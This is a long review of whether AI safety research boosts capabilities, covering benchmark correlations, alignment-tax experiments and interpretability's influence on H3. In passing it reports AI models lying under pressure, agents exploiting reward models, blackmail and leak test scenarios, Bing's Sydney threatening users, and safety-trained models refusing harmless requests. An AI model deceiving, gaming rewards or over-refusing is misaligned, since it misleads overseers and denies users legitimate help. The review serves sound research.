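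Two benchmarks on the same topic can correlate quite differently with general capability. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise the right answer to a moral question, while the sycophancy test measures what the model tends to do. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions that give enough information to answer and another set that don't. Scores on the questions with enough information correlated with capability at 0.77, and scores on the others at −0.37. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results from the first set as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

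The correlation also depends on how calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) is measured. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds a penalty to calibration error. In the simplest case, this penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) for answers that are right with probability *p*. Suppose one model is 70% confident and right 70% of the time, and another is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the penalty is 0.21 for the first and about 0.05 for the second. Differences in Brier score between models therefore mostly reflect how much the models know.

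### Safety gains at fixed accuracy

Safety can be improved separately from general ability even when the two are strongly correlated. In an example from Hendrycks and Mazeika, image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet was plotted against their anomaly-detection scores, and ordinary models lay along a rising line. One kind of method only moved a model up along the line, while others lifted it above the line.

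Differential progress is a model's height above the trend line between general ability and safety scores. A correlation describes only that line, so it can't show whether a particular method would move a model along the line or off it. Showing that requires testing one model before and after applying the method. Even the Brier score can measure calibration fairly if the underlying model stays the same.

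Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep adjusting safety scores for general ability. In research on image corruption, early metrics adjusted for general accuracy, but later work returned to unadjusted scores. They prefer benchmarks whose design already removes the effect of capability.

### What a correlation leaves open

These figures show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests, but not that safety research made the models more capable. TruthfulQA scores could have risen with scale even if nobody had done safety research, since a larger model trained on more text can answer more factual questions correctly.

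The correlations suggest that capability side effects are most likely in work that aims to raise a score that correlates with general ability. Ren and colleagues go further and argue that many methods for scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check) are repackaged capability research, because researchers test them on benchmarks such as QuALITY. The correlation alone doesn't show this, since a method could help people supervise a model even if the benchmark used to test it measures little besides reading ability.

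Scale is one common cause, and alignment training may be another. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the forum post that accompanied the study, pointed out that more capable models also tend to be newer and may have had more safety training. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive without any change to the test. One of the study's co-authors agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. He thought the method worked best on models trained in similar ways.

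The study's data show that training matters a lot. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. A likely explanation is that base models have had little training to refuse, so the more capable ones give more competent harmful answers.

The choice of models is a bigger problem when there are few of them. With 26 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6. The 26 chat models were also far from independent, because eight of them were versions of Qwen 1.5. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, and its first seven models suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

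Rank correlations also don't measure the size of the differences between scores. If five models scored between 90.1 and 90.5 in order of capability, the correlation would be 1, but a safety method that added five points would still stand out. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, for example, hardly varied between models.

Some safety properties depend on competence. An assistant that doesn't know which medicines are dangerous together can't give safe advice about them, so a test of that knowledge should correlate with capability. A test can also count incompetence as safety. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of 18 models and was one of the weakest on graduate-level science questions.

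Ren and colleagues respond to the point about competence by arguing that if a property improves as models become more capable, ordinary progress will take care of it, and safety researchers should work on something else. This claim about priorities assumes that the trend will continue and go far enough, but trends can reverse. In early tests, larger models did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more popular misconceptions, and scores began to rise with scale only later.

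### Results from newer models

The largest follow-up broadly supports the original finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that ranked models reliably. They compared benchmarks in pairs instead of calculating a single capability score. Except on tests of refusal, safety rankings correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. This held for tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, although the correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

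BBQ, a bias benchmark, is partly a test of reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, with correlations 0.15 higher on average. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

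Desai and colleagues also found that, across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks tended to agree if both used a language model to grade the answers. This predicted agreement better than a shared topic did. Some of the correlations in this literature may therefore reflect the form of the test rather than safety or capability.

Results for behaviour under pressure or attack are less stable. Wang and colleagues measured general ability with two knowledge tests and compared it with how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 for 21 models from 2024 and 2025, but −0.16 after they added 19 more. The correlation for jailbreak resistance rose from 0.08 to 0.34 after a similar expansion. Both changes could be due to chance. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations for jailbreak resistance in 2024. *PropensityBench*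 (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models.

Wang and colleagues also calculated correlations between safety and general ability among models from the same developer. These varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Models from different developers often differed widely in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. This fits the idea that developers' training choices matter a good deal, though there were too few models from each company to establish it.

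*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt to separate a safety property, honesty, from knowledge. It gives models a reason to make a false statement, then asks neutral questions to find out what they believe. A model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is true. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60.

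Later results on honesty are mixed:

- *DeepSight* (2026) found that open models with more than 30 billion weights averaged 0.47 on MASK, against 0.40 for smaller ones, which goes against the original trend.
- *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported nearly equal accuracy for two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (86%) and Claude 4 Sonnet (85%), but honesty scores of 69% and 94%.
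- *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which tested models for use by the Dutch government, found a weak positive trend overall. But GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty.

The two Claude models are the most informative comparison because honesty rose by 25 points while accuracy hardly changed. Something other than factual knowledge must explain the gain, plausibly alignment training.

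Safety benchmarks that don't rise with capability don't all measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data to compare these benchmarks. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, which agreed closely, many had little correlation with one another. A method can therefore make differential progress on jailbreaks and none on sycophancy, which a researcher who reports only one of the two will miss.

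## Experiments on alignment training and general performance

Testing one model before and after alignment training can show what the training did, which correlations between finished models cannot. Most early experiments of this kind used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Since 2025, many have studied safety training for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The results range from severe losses to modest gains in general performance.

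### From comparisons to a trained model

Christiano and colleagues developed the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the goal of a task like scrambling an egg is hard to specify correctly. Christiano (2023) later gave a longer-term reason in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He expected the simplest workable alignment strategies to have people judge an AI system's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems. He wanted a basic version working first, so that researchers could study how it fails.

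In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the one that looked closer to the task. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the agent to earn as much predicted reward as possible. The contractors then compared clips of the agent's new behaviour. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

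The reward model gives each clip a score and uses the gap between two scores to predict how likely a person is to prefer one clip to the other. If the scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Chess ratings predict who will win from the gap between two players' ratings in much the same way. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. With the same scores, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second.

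Agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well on simulated robot tasks as agents that could see the true score. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than a standard agent trained on the game's own score. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, while the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. So even in the first experiments, there was a case where a method meant for alignment made an agent more capable.

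Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT by adapting the method to language models in three steps. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the reward model was trained on all of them with the loss described above. Finally, the model answered 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made the answers that the reward model scored highly more likely.

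The last step needs a safeguard, because the reward model is only an imperfect imitation of the contractors. A language model that chases its score without limit will find answers that score well but that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained the model to maximise this quantity, averaged over prompts and answers:

reward − β × log(probability of the answer under the new model ÷ its probability under the supervised model)

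The second term penalizes the new model for differing from the model produced in the first step. With β at 0.02, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.14 points for an answer that the new model is 1,000 times as likely to give as the first-step model is. People gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty or with β at 2.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples of the desired behaviour, so good prompting can recover some of the gain, but far from all of it. Raters also preferred the finished model to one fine-tuned only on written answers about 73% of the time, so reinforcement learning improved on imitation alone.

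This was a gain in usefulness, but on standard language tests, reinforcement learning alone made the largest model worse at several tasks. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by continuing to train the model on next-word prediction during reinforcement learning, using the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt.

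| Test | GPT-3 | After human feedback | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

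Mixing in pretraining data worked less well without worked examples in the prompt. In that setting, training on human feedback cut the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing raised it only to 15.2. In tests on the smallest model, even a drift penalty 100 times the usual size didn't repair the losses. Recovery seems to have required the pretraining data itself, which suggests that much of the alignment tax was ordinary forgetting.

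### Do larger models escape the tax?

A month later, Anthropic published a more optimistic result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained models of many sizes on two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which training then discouraged.

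The researchers averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. Human feedback made small models considerably less accurate. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question, and stayed level when it also contained worked examples. Human feedback also improved the programming scores of models already fine-tuned on code, probably because they became better at following instructions in general. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment experiments on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had likewise found that modest interventions did not harm large models.

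Size can't be the whole explanation, because the InstructGPT model that lost 18 points in reading comprehension was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest. The two companies also used different base models, data and tests, and Anthropic skipped fine-tuning on written answers. No experiment has tested the effect of each difference separately.

Anthropic's models trained with human feedback lost their advantage, on average, when every model saw worked examples in the prompt. If the training had taught them new facts or skills, they should have kept that advantage. The training seems to have had the same effect as the examples, which make clear what kind of answer the question calls for.

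OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 fit this interpretation. Its 2023 technical report compares the model's scores on the multiple-choice parts of a range of school, university and professional exams before and after human feedback training. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that the training had not substantially changed the model's underlying ability. The training did harm calibration. GPT-4's confidence in its answers to a broad knowledge test matched its accuracy very closely before the training, and clearly less well afterwards. The exam average is weak evidence of how the training affected essays or conversation, where a base model is hard to test fairly.

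Other models did lose some general ability after alignment training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that training on human feedback worsened performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, much as OpenAI had found in 2022. The best remedy they tested, merging the weights of different versions of the model, still left a slight loss.

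### Grading reasoning step by step

In 2023, OpenAI researchers reported that a method with a safety motive had raised test scores. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al.) compared two kinds of reward model for mathematics. In outcome supervision, the reward model learns only whether the final answer is right. In process supervision, it learns from human marks on each step of the working. The safety argument for process supervision is that a model rewarded only for outcomes may reach them by reasoning nobody would approve of, while step-by-step grading rewards working that people have read.

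Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on individual solution steps. A model derived from GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems, and each reward model picked the solution it rated highest. The process-supervised model picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-supervised model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. They called this improvement a negative alignment tax.

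The gain is real but narrow, because the reward models only chose among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions didn't get any better at mathematics, and writing 1,860 of them takes a great deal of compute. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on easier, primary-school problems and found similar accuracy in the final answers. Process supervision mainly reduced the number of right answers with faulty working.

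Today's reasoning models were mostly trained by rewarding correct final answers rather than individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 after training it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists process reward models as a separate way of getting models to reason. DeepSeek reported that it had tried them and found that steps are hard to define and hard to check automatically, and that a model can learn to exploit the grader. R1's training is therefore closer to the outcome supervision that Lightman and colleagues used as a baseline.

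Safety research may still have helped indirectly. By 2025, developers had years of practice at reinforcement learning on language models, much of it from human feedback projects, and DeepSeek's algorithm kept a penalty for drifting from a reference model. A program that checks answers replaces the reward model. But rewarding an agent for a verifiable result is much older than human feedback training, as Go and chess systems show, so process supervision deserves little credit for current reasoning models.

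### The safety tax on reasoning models

The alignment tax, which researchers now often call the safety tax, reappeared with reasoning models. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, in five passes through the data. They compared two datasets. Responses in DirectRefusal have a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long chains of reasoning. The accuracy figures below are averages over competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

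| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but erased everything it had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by seven points and cut harmful answers by about half. The SafeChain paper had reported improvements in some reasoning scores, which Huang and colleagues could not confirm.

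Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable, but their results for two other models make this doubtful. On one model, LIMO, SafeChain cut accuracy on the science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered accuracy by only one point, but it also reduced harmful answers by less than in s1.1-32B. They suspect that accuracy fell so little because a related model had written the SafeChain responses, so training on them changed the model's behavior less.

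The experiment's fine-tuning data also made a loss of reasoning ability more likely. It contained no mathematics, science or harmless questions, and the 1,000 DirectRefusal examples in effect trained the model to answer after barely thinking. A developer who wanted to preserve the model's reasoning ability would mix in reasoning problems, as Ouyang and colleagues mixed in pretraining text.

Later researchers have tried several ways of lowering the tax. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples, following the idea that familiar-looking text does less damage. It reports favourable trade-offs on two model families. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off, so brevity can't be the only problem with DirectRefusal. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), supervised safety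 training weakened reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning in models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic alignment text to the pretraining data, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed recent comparison. It applied its own method and several competing methods to three sizes of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The general score below averages two tests of mathematics, two of programming and one of broad knowledge.

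| Method | Change in general score, 1.5B | 7B | 14B | Safety score, 7B (44.0 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 (supervised) | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.7 | 82.8 |
| Alpha-Align (reinforcement learning) | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.0 | 67.8 |
| TARS (reinforcement learning) | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 73.0 |
| SAVeR² (reinforcement learning with reasoning problems mixed in) | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 | 92.8 |

Larger safety gains did not come with larger losses in reasoning. Alpha-Align lost the most reasoning ability at 7B and gained the least safety, while SAVeR² lost the least and gained the most. Alpha-Align's result also shows that reinforcement learning alone doesn't protect reasoning.

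SAVeR² works partly by editing the training updates. At each step, the researchers calculate which change to the weights would most improve safety and which would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. For example, in a model with only two weights, the safety update might be (3, −2) and the reasoning update (0, 1). The −2 would move the second weight in the wrong direction for reasoning, so the researchers would change the safety update to (3, 0). This protects reasoning only for small steps, and only on the kinds of problem in the training set.

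Sun and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they write that the method effectively eliminates the tax. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. When they applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, its score on the knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Some of the gains are also tiny. The 14B model's five-test average rose by less than 0.7 points, the amount that one more correct answer on the 30-question AIME 2024 would add.

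The comparison also does not isolate the effect of safety training. SAVeR² trains on mathematics and programming problems as well as safety examples, while the baseline model had neither, so the extra reasoning practice could hide a loss from the safety examples. A fairer test would train a second copy of the model on the same reasoning problems without the safety examples. When Sun and colleagues left out the reasoning problems instead, the 7B model did worse on both of the mathematics and programming tests they reported.

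Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which these tests don't measure. A customer who asks how to kill a Python process and gets a refusal has a worse product, even if the model does well at mathematics. The 7B model in the table refused 48% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, up from 5% before safety training. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%, with slightly lower safety scores.

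*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, sensibly recommends that researchers measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss in performance is unavoidable. The largest losses came from narrow training on refusals, and the smallest from methods designed to preserve reasoning. Clear improvements in reasoning from safety training are much rarer, and reasoning problems in the training mix are often a plausible cause.

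### New ability or easier access to old ability?

A model that scores higher after training may have learned to do something new, or it may now do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The results for Anthropic's models and GPT-4 suggest the second explanation for gains from training on human feedback. Researchers disagree about which explanation applies to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which raises test scores much more.

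Yue and colleagues set off the argument in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An invented example with two problems shows why the choice of *k* matters:

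| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has more than doubled the model's score on a single attempt. But the trained model no longer uses the approach that occasionally solved problem B, so the untrained model scores much higher with 100 attempts.

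Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models, across mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, did let models solve new problems. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, made models more efficient at finding solutions that the base model could already reach.

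One reply is that the base models were often guessing. Many mathematics problems have short numerical answers, and a model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the working by hand and found valid solutions to most of the hard problems they examined. Wen and colleagues (2025) used another language model to check working on a larger scale, and counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model did better than the base model on recent competition problems at every number of attempts they tried. This result depends on how well the checking model can spot bad reasoning.

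Another reply is that Yue and colleagues tested models that had been trained too briefly. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at the chip company NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. On some logic puzzles, the base model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained model usually succeeded. The gains were clearest on tasks where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems that the base model already did well at, longer training added little or narrowed what the model could solve.

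A base model's "reach" also becomes less meaningful as *k* grows. A language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would write a correct proof of any theorem that has a short one, but we wouldn't say it could already prove the theorem. The base model's successes in 100 or 200 attempts are useful if a program can check the answers. Otherwise, someone has to find the one good answer among 200, and a model that gets it right the first time is far more capable in practice.

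Single-attempt reliability is probably the more important measure for the speed of AI progress, because customers pay for it and AI agents need it to get through long tasks. The pass@k results matter more for how far a training method can go. If alignment training only brings out abilities from pretraining, improving it lets companies use those abilities sooner but doesn't raise the limit set by pretraining. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses a related hypothesis, that some post-training changes refusals more readily than knowledge and reasoning. The evidence is compatible with this in some models but doesn't show that training leaves core reasoning unchanged in all of them.

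### Would human feedback training have come anyway?

Even if human feedback did little for exam scores, it may have sped up AI by making chatbots popular. Christiano argued in early 2023 that this effect was small because the method wasn't yet very important to companies' revenue, imitation of good answers worked nearly as well, and others would have adopted human feedback as the money at stake grew. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and may have brought powerful AI a few days closer.

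Critics in the replies found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, which had come out a few weeks earlier and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. The most persistent critic argued that human feedback was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that the effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also pointed out that no company focused on capabilities had built its own human feedback system in the well over a year that GPT-3 had been available. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* adds that markets find good ideas quickly only when many informed people are competing, and that few people were working on leading language models before ChatGPT.

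Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded for other reasons. It was free and easy to use, OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and its underlying model was much better than the original GPT-3. He argued that most people hadn't noticed how far language models had come, and would have found out soon anyway. He also thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at human feedback or something equally good without the safety team. The critic answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, so what he would have done is weak evidence of what an ordinary capability researcher would have done.

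Christiano and the critic turned out to disagree less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. The critic was counting AI investment very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that as plausible and thought it might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He put the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks. The critic's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. Neither estimate was based on a measurement, but the critic's was higher because he thought the new money would go more directly into building advanced AI and might make the race worse.

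Part of the dispute is about how much better human feedback works than imitation, which experiments can address. The InstructGPT result counts against Christiano's claim that imitation works "nearly as well", since raters preferred the model with reinforcement learning 73% of the time. But that rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers were, and most of the differences could be slight.

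Commenters suggested comparing two of OpenAI's commercial models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the first by supervised fine-tuning on outputs that people had rated highly, and the second by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. One user who tried text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT thought ChatGPT was far better at dialogue. OpenAI warned in its documentation that its models might also differ in their training data, which could account for some of the difference in performance. Both models also learned from human feedback, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of removing it.

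The critic's other example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some of its users in February 2023. If Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, as one commenter guessed, its behaviour would suggest that companies need the method to make a chatbot they can sell. Another commenter thought instead that Microsoft had trained it badly, since older models without reinforcement learning did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. The example does point to a limit of average ratings, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care less about its typical answer than about the worst one in a million.

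In a better experiment, researchers would train two versions of the same base model, spending the same amount on human labour for each. One version would learn by imitating written conversations, and the other by reinforcement learning from human comparisons. The researchers would then release both to similar groups of users and record how many people came back, how many paid, and how often each version did something that would embarrass the company. If the two did about equally well, ChatGPT would probably have succeeded without the safety team's method, and Christiano would be mostly right. A large gap in serious failures would support his critics.

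The timing would still be uncertain, because it depends on what other companies were doing before November 2022. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But one of Sparrow's senior authors was Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier started OpenAI's team for training language models on human feedback, so Sparrow isn't an independent discovery. Project plans, budgets and job advertisements from companies with no such connection would be better evidence. If several of them were already building similar systems, the safety team saved the industry a few months at most. If they began only after reading the InstructGPT paper or seeing ChatGPT, the critics' larger estimates would be more plausible.

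## Interpretability findings that shaped later models

Interpretability usually affects later models less directly than alignment training does. One group explains part of a network, and another group reads the explanation and designs a different network. Whether that counts as a side effect of safety research depends on whether the designers used the finding, whether safety researchers made it, and whether the gain lasted in large models. The last question matters because many ideas that help small models stop helping in large ones.

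The usual example is Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, whose designers used tests inspired by Anthropic's work on induction heads.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Maria Okafor" and "Maria" appears again a page later, the head attends to the earlier "Okafor" and makes it more likely to come next. Induction heads work even on random sequences of tokens, so the model can't be relying on phrases it memorised in training.

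Induction takes two attention heads in different layers. One gives each token a record of the token before it. The other, called the induction head, finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token and copies that earlier token into the prediction. A model with only one layer of attention can't do this.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. The researchers studied 34 transformers during training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. Removing the heads from small models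 greatly reduced in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Later experiments extended the causal evidence somewhat. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing induction heads reduced models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence task. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads than with them, but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

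This was safety research. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic hoped that reverse-engineering models would help people deal with current safety problems and anticipate future ones. They were also interested in the sudden change during training because dangerous behaviour might appear just as abruptly.

### How recall tests led to H3

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State-space models, which come from control engineering and signal processing, avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. For each token they compute:

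*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ  and  *y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the input, *x*ᵢ is the summary (the "state") and *y*ᵢ is the output. Training sets the matrices **A** to **D**. In 2022 these models did well on audio and other long signals but were clearly worse than transformers at language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, using small tests based on the tasks that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. In the induction-head test, a model reads a string of random symbols and must recall which one followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a key, "a", and must answer "2". The table shows the accuracy of two-layer models, including two earlier state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS).

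| Test | Guessing | S4D | GSS | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5.0% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25.0% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

In a blog post about *H3*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023) described a longer version of associative recall. S4D scored 20.1% on it, GSS scored 27.1% and H3 scored 99.1%.

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens at different places in the text. They built H3 to supply both. As in attention, each layer turns its input into three signals, called **Q**, **K** and **V**. H3 then computes:

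**Q** ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(**K**) ⊙ **V**)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. SSM_shift and SSM_diag are state-space models. SSM_shift stores the last few tokens, and SSM_diag can hold information for the whole text. The next table shows, step by step, a simplified H3 unit that handles the key "a".

| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
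| Is this token "a"? (**K** and **Q**) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Was the previous token "a"? (shifted **K**) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value let into memory | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output (memory × **Q**) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

One multiplication stores the value that follows "a", and the other outputs it when "a" appears again. This resembles what a pair of attention heads does, but without comparing every token with every other.

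### Perplexity and speed

Fu and colleagues then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's next-token predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| GSS | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
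| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

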